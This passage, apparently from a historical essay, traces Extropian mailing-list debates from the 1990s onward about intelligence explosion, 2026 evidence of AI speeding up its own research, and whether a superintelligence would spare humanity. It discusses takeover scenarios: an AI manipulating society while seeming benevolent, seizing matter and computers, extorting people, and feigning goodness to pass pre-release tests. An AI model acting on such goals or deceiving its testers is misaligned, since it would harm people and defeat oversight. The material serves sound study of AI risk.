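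Clemmensen conceded that the swell "has history on its side". Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence without producing a spike. But he thought history was no guide, because the spike "can only happen once".

He was right that a list of past inventions can't rule out a first occurrence. A society that had gone through a spike would no longer be debating whether spikes are possible, so those still debating would have seen no earlier spike, whichever side was correct. But the same reply could be used to defend a prediction of any unprecedented event, and it leaves the spike supported only by an account of how the next technique would differ from printing. Sandberg accepted that everything depended on this difference. History can help to measure it, because people can check how much each earlier tool sped up the making of the next.

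### The UberTool debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, argued about the same question with Yudkowsky in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts in a book. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson started from the fact that people use some tools to improve others. Sometimes this forms a loop, in which each tool helps improve the next and the last helps improve the first. When the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all of them improve together in a burst. Most of these bursts soon end. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

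Hanson then asked his readers to imagine themselves as investors reviewing a business plan. A company called UberTool has chosen a set of tools that aid one another and plans to spend millions improving them. It will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, continuing until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. UberTool is much like Clemmensen's student, except that it has paid employees.

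Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California, had made a real attempt of this kind. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had chosen the most powerful invention of the century, understood in detail what to do with it, and directed a skilled team for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson noted that the tools hadn't even made the team much better at improving tools. He concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these come from a large community of people who build and use it.

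Engelbart's laboratory is the nearest thing to a trial of Clemmensen's idea, since it put capable people together with software for improving software. But Engelbart never claimed that he would take over the world, and he had no internet full of idle machines to absorb. The benefits of his work spread over decades as others took up the mouse and hypertext, which fits the gradual swell.

Yudkowsky thought human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not because Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He called a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Hanson wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and he saw no reason why AIs should build on earlier successes any better than human teams with tools.

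If Yudkowsky was right, his argument also counts against Clemmensen, because Engelbart's team, like the student, made better tools but still used them with the same brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of the book suggests. Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted them all. One was a "lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks of information help rivals keep up, because they can copy whatever works. Hanson thought leaks explained why the farmers and manufacturers who started early never took over completely, while the form of life that now covers the Earth eliminated every trace of its competitors. That form of life was not a human invention, however, and it took longer than a week to win.

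### A condition for acceleration that sustains itself

By 2026 AI companies were using AI to write much of their own code, and economists had expressed the old argument as an inequality. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency, A, so that it is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

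They ask whether growth in A would speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. The answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by one per cent. If Ȧ is the rate of improvement in A, and C is the capability of the AI that helps with the research, acceleration sustains itself when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

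The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make the AI model more capable and the model then finds better algorithms. If the total is below 1, growth fizzles out (d = 3 in the example). At exactly 1 growth is exponential (d = 2), and above 1 it accelerates (d = 1).

Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even if research is fully automated, progress can fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. They also cite estimates that the first term is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research. The thirty years of hardware gains that Clemmensen cited therefore came from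 an industry that had to keep increasing its research effort.

The same paper gives numerical examples of Sandberg's bottlenecks. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI helps with only one of them. If the two cost the same at the start, making one free only halves the total. The paper calls the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI begins to help with the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip.

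The paper complicates Sandberg's view of general and specific amplification. A loop needs only skill at improving AI, so it could run away without any gain in general ability. Clemmensen had defined intelligence narrowly for the same reason. But such a runaway might do little for the rest of the economy, whereas >Web also had to run companies and order machine tools.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that self-improvement can run away only if gains in research productivity outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. It adds that this threshold isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, so a system could cross it while still worse than people at most things, and a brilliant system might not cross it.

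### How easy the improvements are to find

Some data now support Hanson's claim about small improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The Decoder reported figures on it from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Contestants made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements, or about 4 per cent each. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1 per cent took around 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate an average improvement takes about 70 hours, whereas Clemmensen's student needed less than two hours for several.

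Both men could cite this result in support of their views, because the improvement was large, a factor of 33, but came from many small improvements that a community found.

METR also gave six AI models the contest's record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. Several well-known researchers had remarked that agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new agent brings a burst of progress, and further improvements are then harder to reach until someone builds a more capable agent.

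### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

The latest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff over eleven weeks. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

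METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends on the analysis. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

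A new method can speed up progress without any loop. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated since 2023, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But those models arrived before October 2025, so they are already part of the earlier trend that METR compared with the past year, and they can't easily explain a further change after it.

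Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures cover different periods, and people may misjudge their own output. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic had warned in June that an eightfold rise in the code its engineers merged probably overstated the real gain. Sandberg would have suspected a bottleneck, such as experiments that take just as long however quickly their code is written.

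METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

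The loop also still depends on people. METR judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A month earlier, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) had found no publicly known system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successor.

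A doubled pace is good evidence that progress in AI research speeds up further progress, but it doesn't show that the total in the inequality exceeds 1. The total exceeds 1 only if the pace would keep rising with staff and computing power fixed, and the leading companies had been doubling or tripling their staff every year. From the data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9 per cent, and rising, so the effect would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. In the same month the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, put the shortfall at five to ten times. Both estimates are careful, but they differ too much to establish how near the threshold is.

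In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz read METR's findings as a sign that AI might fully automate its own improvement in less than a year, though he called this a naive extrapolation. Even that extrapolation gave a timescale of months, not days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If the first step in the example took six weeks instead of two hours, the d = 1 case would need twelve weeks to run away. Each training run would also have to take half as long as the last, until a whole run took seconds. Clemmensen's student didn't have to wait for long training runs, because he could rewrite his program and restart it the same night.

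## Whether a superintelligence would spare people

If >Web could become more capable than all of humanity within weeks, people would survive only if it had a use for them or wanted them alive. Subscribers argued about both possibilities between 30 August and 4 September 1996, mostly in a thread called "Thinking about the future". One asked why an AI would want to destroy people, since it needs no food or shelter. Clemmensen replied that it might kill them without wanting to, as a side effect of doing something else.

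He never set the argument out in order, but his posts from that week contain these steps:

1. The first superintelligence that matters will want more intelligence.
2. It will therefore want more computers, which take matter and energy.
3. It will soon be able to get these without help from people.
4. Unless it actively wants to preserve people, it will have no reason to avoid killing them.

### Why it would want more intelligence

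On 30 August Clemmensen gave two reasons for focusing on an SI that wants to become more intelligent. First, he argued that if people can produce one SI, they can probably produce many, but one with this motive has positive feedback built in and would leave the rest behind, making it the only "relevant" one. Second, he thought that the creators would share the motive ("Otherwise, why create an SI?") and that in a collaboration between a human and a computer, the creator would be part of the result.

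People could have other reasons for creating an SI, such as curing a disease or getting rich. In the story Clemmensen himself told six weeks later, the student only wanted a better decision-support system. The idea that the most ambitious SI would outgrow its rivals is more convincing, but it requires rivals, and Clemmensen expected the first SI to take over before a second existed.

The next day Clemmensen wrote that a more intelligent SI could achieve most goals more easily, so it would probably want more intelligence whatever its final goals were. This reason doesn't depend on rivals or creators. He applied the same reasoning to people, arguing that anyone who wanted nanotechnology or uploading would probably get there fastest by developing an SI first.

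This is very close to what writers on AI later called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's later version includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Clemmensen had the points about intelligence and resources in 1996, but not the one about keeping goals unchanged, and he generally assumed the opposite. Bostrom posted in the same thread and Clemmensen answered him there, so Bostrom could have got the idea from him, but no surviving source shows that he did. The idea is also simple enough for several people to have thought of it independently.

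Clemmensen wrote "most" goals, which allows for exceptions. A program whose only goal is to add up a column of figures and then stop has little use for more intelligence. But such a program wouldn't take over the internet, so it doesn't weaken his argument about superintelligences that would.

### Destruction without malice

Bostrom thought a single malicious machine would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades. In his post of 3 September, he wrote that people would switch off a moderately intelligent AI if it misbehaved in a laboratory, but a machine a million times faster than a brain might manipulate society through suggestions that all seemed reasonable, while appearing to care about everyone's welfare. Its power to do this would depend on how many patterns in human behaviour it could find that people had missed.

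Hanson agreed that a hostile AI far ahead of everyone else would have people at its mercy, as would a person who alone controlled any vastly superior technology, including "homemade black holes". But he expected any AI to have rivals of similar ability, "so they can police each other". That is plausible if minds improve gradually in many places, but it would protect people only if the AIs' rules covered people too. AIs might stop one another from stealing computers and still let one of them clear away a city to build more.

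Clemmensen told Bostrom that a malicious AI would need weeks, not decades. He added that even without malice, an AI was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had "the active preservation of humanity as a goal". He gave the example of a superintelligence that turns all the mass in the solar system into computers, which he said was "likely to be unhealthy for the humans".

In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) doubted that even a malicious superintelligence would destroy civilisation. He accepted that it could if that was its main project, but he expected it to have many projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation, and thought that these would weaken its destructive wishes. He compared this to the way people's desires for sex, money and influence usually outweigh their bloodlust, because violence makes those things harder to get. He admitted that he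 might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for counterarguments.

Clemmensen replied that an SI might decide that having as much computing power as possible would best serve its goals, which he thought was true of many goals. It might then convert everything into computers, wiping out humanity in the process. This is a good answer to Forste, who argued against the idea that an SI would want to kill people but didn't rule out one that doesn't care whether they die. Having many projects could even make an SI more dangerous, since every project that needs computing power adds to its demand for matter.

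On the other hand, only one of those projects would have to involve living people. The Earth has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of its light. An SI that controlled the whole solar system could leave people the Earth and its sunlight while giving up almost nothing, so even a weak preference for their survival might be enough to save them, but an SI with no such preference would use the Earth as well.

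The SI would have to give up much more to spare people before it had left the Earth. In January 2001 a subscriber named Spike Jones hoped that machines and people could coexist because they had "different diets and different habitats". He thought that superintelligence would bring super emotions and that "a super AI would love us", and J. R. Molloy agreed. Eugene Leitl replied that the diet was the same, energy and atoms, and so was the habitat, "surface of the Earth, at least initially". On Clemmensen's timetable, the most dangerous period would run from when the SI stopped needing human workers until it had plenty of resources elsewhere, and a weak preference for sparing people might not protect anyone during that time.

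### The Hayek argument

Clemmensen thought people would be useful to an SI for a while. It could hire them by letter or telephone, as people hire one another, and could easily arrange bank accounts and valid credit card numbers. More had argued that superintelligence would probably arrive before very good robots, and that people would have a strong position as long as an SI needed them for physical work. But he warned that an SI inside the computer networks people depended on could still extort a great deal from them.

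Forste thought people's usefulness would last. In a passage that Clemmensen quoted on 31 August, Forste noted that people search the web before they try to work something out from scratch. He argued that an SI would likewise solve more problems by cooperating with human researchers "than if it eats them". Clemmensen agreed about the early stages, but he expected that the SI would soon be able to derive knowledge from first principles faster than it could get it by asking.

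Forste's main reply drew on Friedrich Hayek, an economist who argued that no central planner can run an economy as well as a market can. Much of the knowledge an economy uses is local. A farmer knows which field floods, and a mechanic knows which lorry won't start on a cold morning. Nobody can collect all of this knowledge in one place, but prices let people act on what others know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

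Forste applied this to superintelligence. He argued that an SI by itself can only compute, so it would need an enormous network of sensors and machinery to do anything in the world. Five billion human beings, whom he called "sophisticated supercomputers", already had excellent senses and hands, as well as local information about resources that the SI might want. He thought the only effective ways to get at all of this were to trade with people or to "uplift" them towards the SI's own level. He wanted it to uplift the transhumanists who consented and trade with everyone else. If Clemmensen was seriously worried, Forste suggested, he should look for flaws in Hayek's arguments before anybody built an SI.

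Clemmensen answered the next day that people had only short-term value, as a source of knowledge and as a workforce. Employing them would take contracts and management, he argued, and the SI could soon do better with nanotechnology or even ordinary general-purpose robots. He thought the SI could derive most human knowledge from first principles and get much of the rest by uploading people who consented.

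The reply about labour is hard to fault if the SI really can build such robots. The reply about knowledge is weaker, because someone or something has to observe which field floods; it can't be computed from first principles. But the SI could put sensors in the fields, and once it had bought the farms it would need to know much less about how their former owners ran them. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind concerns what people want and how to supply it, and an SI that isn't trying to supply it can do without that knowledge.

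Economists have another argument for trade, the law of comparative advantage, which Sandberg mentioned in the debate Hanson organised in 1998. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose an SI can make either 1,000 machine parts or 1,000 designs in a day, and a town can make either ten parts or one design. The town must give up ten parts to produce a design, while the SI gives up only one. If they exchange five parts for each design, the town can trade its ten parts for two designs, twice as many as it could have made. The SI gives up two parts to make those designs and receives ten, so it gains eight parts a day.

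But if the SI could use the town's land and electricity to make more than eight extra parts a day, it would do better to take them. The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and assumes that each party keeps what it owns. An SI would leave people their property if something equally powerful enforced the rules, as in Hanson's picture of AIs policing one another, or if it cared about the rules for their own sake. Trade therefore protects people permanently only if one of these conditions holds, and Clemmensen's scenario leaves no rival to enforce the rules.

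### Moral convergence

Clemmensen did not expect people to stay useful, so he hoped that the SI would be moral. He wrote on 4 September that if his own morality contributed to the SI's, the SI would try to preserve "the humanity of those humans who so desire". He admitted that he couldn't justify this by arguing that people would be useful, but he hoped that the SI, with its greater intelligence and knowledge, would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

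He did not say what the reason might be. His hope depends on moral convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent beings come to share the same values whatever values they started with. It also depends on those values including kindness to people. Convergence alone would not guarantee this, since all superintelligences might come to agree that the matter in planets should be used for something else.

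Clemmensen was much more confident that an SI's starting point wouldn't matter than that its values would be good. In his April 1996 paper, he imagined people deliberately trying to build a "good" SI. Either it would tell them that it "would have been 'good' anyway", or it would turn out bad despite their efforts. *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, a post that is almost certainly his, makes the same prediction for a designed SI, on the grounds that it would control its own development. Yet he told Bostrom on 3 September that he was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help an SI develop a morality that included people. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because they couldn't help if nothing about the SI's origins lasted.

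The same problem came up that month in the argument over whether superintelligences would send probes to other stars. Clemmensen suggested that they might all have reached the "super-logical conclusion" that star travel was not worth the resources. Hanson replied that their motivations would probably be diverse unless some process pushed them towards conformity. He wrote that such a process might exist, but that this made Clemmensen's conclusion only possible rather than plausible.

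Clemmensen proposed that a very fast mind would have to wait so long, by its own clock, to benefit from a probe that it would prefer to keep the matter as computing power. A signal takes more than eight years to reach the nearest star and return, which a mind a million times faster than a human one would experience as more than eight million years. That delay would deter only a mind that disliked waiting, and Hanson answered that he didn't see why computer hardware should determine how much a superintelligence discounts the future.

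Hanson's objection applies to moral values too. Scientists who start with different opinions about the speed of light come to agree because they can measure it. An SI can't learn from any measurement that its preferences are mistaken, unless there are moral facts to discover.

In his contribution to the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky assumed that there was an ultimate good but admitted that he could not work out what it was. He thought people should aim for higher intelligence and leave the question to superintelligences, which would be better at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. He wrote that he didn't know whether a singularity would upgrade people or take them apart "for spare atoms", and that if he had to choose between people and the new minds, he would side with the new minds. He argued that anyone the new minds exterminated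 would agree with their reasons if given the same intelligence.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky stated the convergence claim in a message about which subscribers could be trusted with early access to superhuman intelligence. He thought he and another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, could be trusted because neither would do anything irrevocable until he was superintelligent enough to have reached the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with".

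Even if moral facts exist, a machine could work out exactly what morality requires and not care. Yudkowsky's most important claim is therefore that a superintelligence would be more likely to be influenced by the good, and he offered no argument for it in either text. In 1998 he did consider the alternative that morality is arbitrary and comes from evolution, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong". In 1999 he allowed that "late-term Powers", fully developed superintelligences, might be sensitive to their initial conditions, but he was more worried that somebody in the first stage of becoming superhuman would run amok.

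He later became far less hopeful. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, which covers a debate between him and three other Extropians, reports that he believes a superintelligence built with the opaque methods of today's language models would inevitably lead to human extinction.

### The park benches

Bostrom rejected moral convergence in the same 1998 debate. He wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not change its most fundamental values afterwards. He thought people were wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and choose a worthier goal, because this tendency was at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

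He didn't explain in that passage why the machine would keep its values, but the usual reason is that it would judge a change to its values as it judges everything else, by the number of benches that would result. If it rewrote itself to care about people, it would build fewer benches, so it would decide against the change. A more intelligent machine would be better at recognizing this.

This reasoning applies best to a machine with one clearly defined goal. People change their deepest values, partly because they have several that conflict and no fixed way of weighing them. A superintelligence that learned its values as a child does, or that included a human being, might change in the same way. A machine could also accidentally lose its goal while rewriting its own code. Such changes would contradict Bostrom's claim, but they would not support moral convergence, because two machines might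 drift in different directions and neither would necessarily become kinder.

If values last, they also make some of the future predictable. Bostrom suggested that the world after a singularity might follow one of several "tracks", each leading to the arrangement of matter that maximizes whatever its rulers value. One could guess the track by asking what the creators of the first superintelligence are likely to want. Clemmensen, by contrast, wrote in May 1998 that any decision a superintelligence made was "beyond analysis by humans". If he meant that strictly, it undermined his own prediction that a superintelligence would want to convert the solar system into computers.

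Bostrom added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build the bench machine. But a parks department might well ask for as many benches as possible and forget to set a limit. In a later version of the example, the machine makes paper clips. A critic writing for IEET, an institute for ethics and technology, describes it destroying humanity "almost as an afterthought", the same kind of side effect Clemmensen described. The critic called the example un-transhumanist because it treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity, but this objection to Bostrom's attitude gives no reason to expect the machine to stop.

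### Where the first values would come from

In the existing-resources scenario, the first values come from the human user, since Clemmensen gave the human the job of setting goals. This is a major advantage because most people already want humanity to survive, so nobody has to write that wish in code. But the outcome then depends on one person whom nobody has chosen. Clemmensen thought that with racist or fascist collaborators, >Web might "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas.

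On Clemmensen's timetable, a >Web that took a month to outgrow a fascist's ideas could act on them everywhere before then. It is also unclear why it would outgrow them, since better computers would not make the person who sets its goals any less prejudiced. If >Web later discards that person, it will presumably keep the goals it already has, unless moral convergence is true. Yudkowsky's fear that an early superhuman might run amok is most serious in this case, and it led him to ask whether the first superhuman mind should be a human or an AI.

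Having a decent person in control would not remove every risk either. Clemmensen's student told his system to improve itself but never told it what the improvement was for. While he remains in charge, his ordinary concern for other people limits what the system does. If the system continues without him, the only goal we can be sure he gave it is to become more capable, and Clemmensen expected a system with that goal to kill people as a side effect.

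In the engineered scenario, the builders have to state what they want or arrange for the machine to learn it, as Sandberg hoped when he suggested bringing an AI up like a child. They have more time to think than the student does, and other people can examine their specification. But the machine has no reason to respect anything they leave out, even something a person would take for granted, such as not melting down the neighbours' cars when told to make as many benches as possible.

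Yudkowsky distrusted specifications for another reason. In 1998 he called it "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because the symbols in a goal can change meaning as the system rewrites itself. An order to serve humans is useless if "humans" can come to include robots or "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He preferred a machine that held only goals it could support by reasoning. Until it knew what was worth doing, it would seek higher intelligence as the best way to find out. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected the machine to lose its goals and become inert.

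On 30 August 1996, Clemmensen described a superintelligence that seeks more intelligence before anything else. Such a machine might need the mass of the solar system to work out whether people matter, and taking that mass would kill them before it had an answer.

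## What each scenario implied for safety work

In April 1996 Clemmensen thought the best thing people could do about the singularity was to hurry it along. In *Paths to the Singularity* he asked whether anyone had a reason to delay it, given that it would happen anyway. He wrote that delay was likely to be futile if whatever existed afterwards turned out bad. If it turned out good, delay would deny its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime, and more species and ecosystems would go extinct.

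Clemmensen also thought it futile to wait until people could design a good superintelligence on purpose. Another group might produce one while the careful designers were "dithering". Or the designers might finish and then learn that the superintelligence would have been good without their efforts, or had turned bad despite them.

He wrote that if people could achieve >Web soon, research in any other field was a waste, and the rational course was to put all useful resources into >Web. He called most other work, apart from keeping civilisation running, "make-work". He admitted that acting on this argument would probably be disruptive.

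### Testing the argument against delay

If S is going to kill everyone, delaying it ten years gives everyone ten more years, so delay isn't futile even in the bad case. Whether that gain outweighs the loss in the good case depends on how long a good S would let people live. In the mid-1990s about 50 million people died each year, out of nearly six billion. If a good S could have given each of them another thousand years, a year's delay would have lost 50 billion years of life in the good case and gained about six billion in the bad case. So Clemmensen was right to prefer speed if he thought the two outcomes were equally likely and nothing could change the odds.

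The result changes if people can use the delay to improve the odds. Suppose the chance of a good S is 50 per cent, and a year of work on its design raises this to 51. On average, the delay would lose 25 million lives and the work would save nearly 60 million. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether Clemmensen is right that the designers would be wasting their time.

In December 1998, Clemmensen posted the best version of the claim that somebody else would reach superintelligence first. He expected different researchers to choose different goals for their AIs, and thought it very likely that at least one would choose "enhance your intelligence" (Clemmensen 1998). He argued that one such AI would be enough to produce superintelligence if enough computers were available.

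How convincing this is depends on how many people could do it. If each of them has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 97 per cent for three people, 37 per cent for a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. In Clemmensen's scenario every good programmer with a workstation counts, so universal restraint is hopeless. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a much larger project, and far fewer groups could have attempted it. Careful design can still help even in a real race, though the race is a reason to start on it early.

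Clemmensen also claimed that design would not affect how S turned out. S would be good "anyway" only if moral convergence is true and favours people. It would be bad regardless of design only if something corrupted even well-designed minds. Goertzel (2001) later raised this possibility in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, guessing that even if programmers made the first AIs warm and friendly, indifference to humans might eventually become "an inexorable attractor". Yudkowsky asked him what forces would create this attractor. The same question applies to Clemmensen, whose paper names no such forces.

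Clemmensen also worried about what >Web might do under a fascist's influence. If that influence could last long enough to be dangerous, a kinder person's influence could also help. When he asked on 3 September how transhumanists could help an SI become moral, he no longer treated such efforts as futile. The late-August discussion may have changed his mind, but he didn't say so.

### Values, upbringing and the police

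More had started that part of the discussion on 26 August 1996. He warned about extortion and wanted superintelligence researchers to pay attention to the values and motivations they built in. His advice assumes that the builders know they are building a mind, whereas Clemmensen's student thinks he is improving a decision-support system.

Sandberg agreed that values were important, but thought they might be hard to code. He liked an idea from David Brin's stories, in which people raise AIs a bit like human children and the AIs acquire human values. He added that an AI living on the net might well join the fight against net censorship, because censorship would limit it, and against Microsoft, because the company's software might not suit a mind spread across many kinds of machine.

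In Sandberg's examples, the AI takes people's side because its interests happen to match theirs, and it could change sides when they stop matching. A good upbringing is supposed to give it a more lasting reason to side with people. But upbringing works on children partly because they are born wanting approval and disliking other people's distress. Someone would have to build equivalent traits into an AI, which would require some of the coding Sandberg hoped to avoid. An upbringing also takes years, during which the AI has to stay weak enough for its parents to correct it. That is possible in Sandberg's gradual succession of minds, but >Web would have the whole internet within hours.

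Hanson thought both men were worrying about the wrong thing. He told More that he attributed "too much to values and too little to social institutions". The United States was usually at peace with Mexico, he wrote, for reasons that had little to do with how much Americans valued Mexican lives. Nations deter one another with armies, laws deter crime, and people need each other. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property, had alliances with different nations and companies, and were not slaves, but he thought people did have reason to fear AIs that could do their jobs better for less money.

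Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that society largely determines what people value. Hanson said no, he meant that legal and military deterrence prevents violence among agents with a wide variety of values. Bostrom concluded that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come. Hanson confirmed this and said that in the worst case, people would hunt the AI down and kill it. If that didn't deter it enough, they might also kill all its kin, which he called "an ancient idea."

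Hanson's approach has a great practical advantage because it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of values or know in advance who is building what. Police, for example, manage thieves without changing their values. But threats work only on someone who expects to lose, and a threat to an AI's kin works only if the AI cares about them. It is also difficult to destroy an AI that has copied itself to a thousand machines.

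### Bostrom's replies

On 3 September Bostrom granted that people could cope with a moderately intelligent AI, even one that ran a banking system. It might cause great economic losses, but hardly total destruction. He worried about a far faster machine that manipulated people. The police can't do much about such a machine if everyone finds its advice reasonable. He was especially worried about this happening when the world was already close to some disaster, such as a deadly virus produced by accident in a medical experiment, or a small incident that led to escalating hatred between China and the United States.

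Hanson had answered that rival AIs would police each other. Bostrom replied the following day that one AI might pull far ahead by improving itself, a view he credited to Clemmensen. He added that if nanotechnology was as powerful as Drexler thought, the AI would need only access to a laboratory, and would win before anyone else realised there was a contest.

Bostrom's other objection applies even if progress is slow. In that case, other people would use the first AI's discoveries to build more AIs, which would in effect be its offspring and might inherit its values. A bad first AI might also influence computer development until the later machines tacitly agreed, without any conspiracy, that they would like to be rid of people.

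He then asked what could make the first AI bad, and listed three causes:

- Somebody makes a mistake in programming it.
- A bad group builds it for military or commercial purposes. A group that can build the first AI is presumably powerful already, success makes it more powerful, and its values probably end up in later AIs too.
- Sufficiently intelligent beings converge on the view that annihilating humans is for the best. Bostrom wondered in brackets whether people should then let it happen.

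He pointed out that even if progress was slow and the first AI had little influence on the rest, policing would fail against a bad group or this grim kind of convergence, because the police would share the offender's values. Rival AIs would be most useful against a programming mistake, as long as they didn't all run the same faulty code.

### Goals, tests and agreements for a designed system

A team that sets out to build a mind can work on the mind's goals before switching it on. In December 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that the team should define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it (Bostrom 1998). He thought the team wouldn't have to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply.

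Yudkowsky warned that a mistake such as a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years while prohibiting them from uploading or even relieving their boredom. Bostrom admitted that a mistake might kill everyone, but he thought that outcome was unlikely and that good safeguards would reduce the risk. For example, a clause could let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other rules. This would help against a rigid definition but would be less effective against the AI Bostrom had described in 1996, because that AI could persuade voters of almost anything.

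Hanson suggested testing AIs before release by creating many different ones, observing how they treated one another in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting those whose behaviour seemed moral. He warned that evolutionary pressures would return once the AIs were in the outside world, so they would stay moral only if moral behaviour was advantageous there. Brown (1998) quoted the proposal and objected that the tests would fail even before release, because even a mildly transhuman AI would guess what was going on and pretend to be good.

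If Brown is right, a test is reliable only while the AI is too weak to see through it. He had proposed building a powerful but limited tool instead of a seed AI. According to the message Yudkowsky answered, the tool would have a single goal, stop once it achieved that goal, and have no module for thinking about its own thoughts. It could write other programs but would not recode itself as it ran. Brown hoped that such tools would help people enhance themselves before an AI could take over. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a program both intelligent enough to be useful and predictable enough to be safe. He thought it might learn about itself through some side effect its programmers hadn't noticed.

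The next day Brown recommended building an AI's components in a carefully chosen order. Developers could begin with a limited program that wrote code, develop it into "the most powerful programmer's tool ever written", and sell it to pay for further research. This plan is cautious if superintelligence requires a designed mind, but if Clemmensen was right, selling the tool would make the seed crystal for superintelligence available to any student with a workstation.

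Hanson later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions of systems. A large AI project produces designs that outsiders could examine, but the student in Clemmensen's scenario runs his design as soon as he produces it, which leaves outsiders no time to examine it first.

### Guarding the network against an unknown programmer

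In January 2002 Clemmensen wrote that an individual or small group could create a superintelligence without warning, and that the breakthrough they needed was getting smaller as computing capacity grew. If nobody knows who these people are, the practical option is to protect the resources they would use.

Eugene Leitl had the most detailed plan for making computers harder to seize, although he rejected Clemmensen's scenario. He thought a superintelligence would not arise spontaneously and that creating one would take a very large engineering effort. But he expected a new superintelligence to bootstrap itself, and thought that securing computers would leave it fewer machines to start with. He considered AI inevitable in the long run and did not oppose it as such, but he objected to starting one while nearly everybody still lived in slow biological bodies on one planet.

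In March 2002 Leitl posted his list of defences. Its main items were these:

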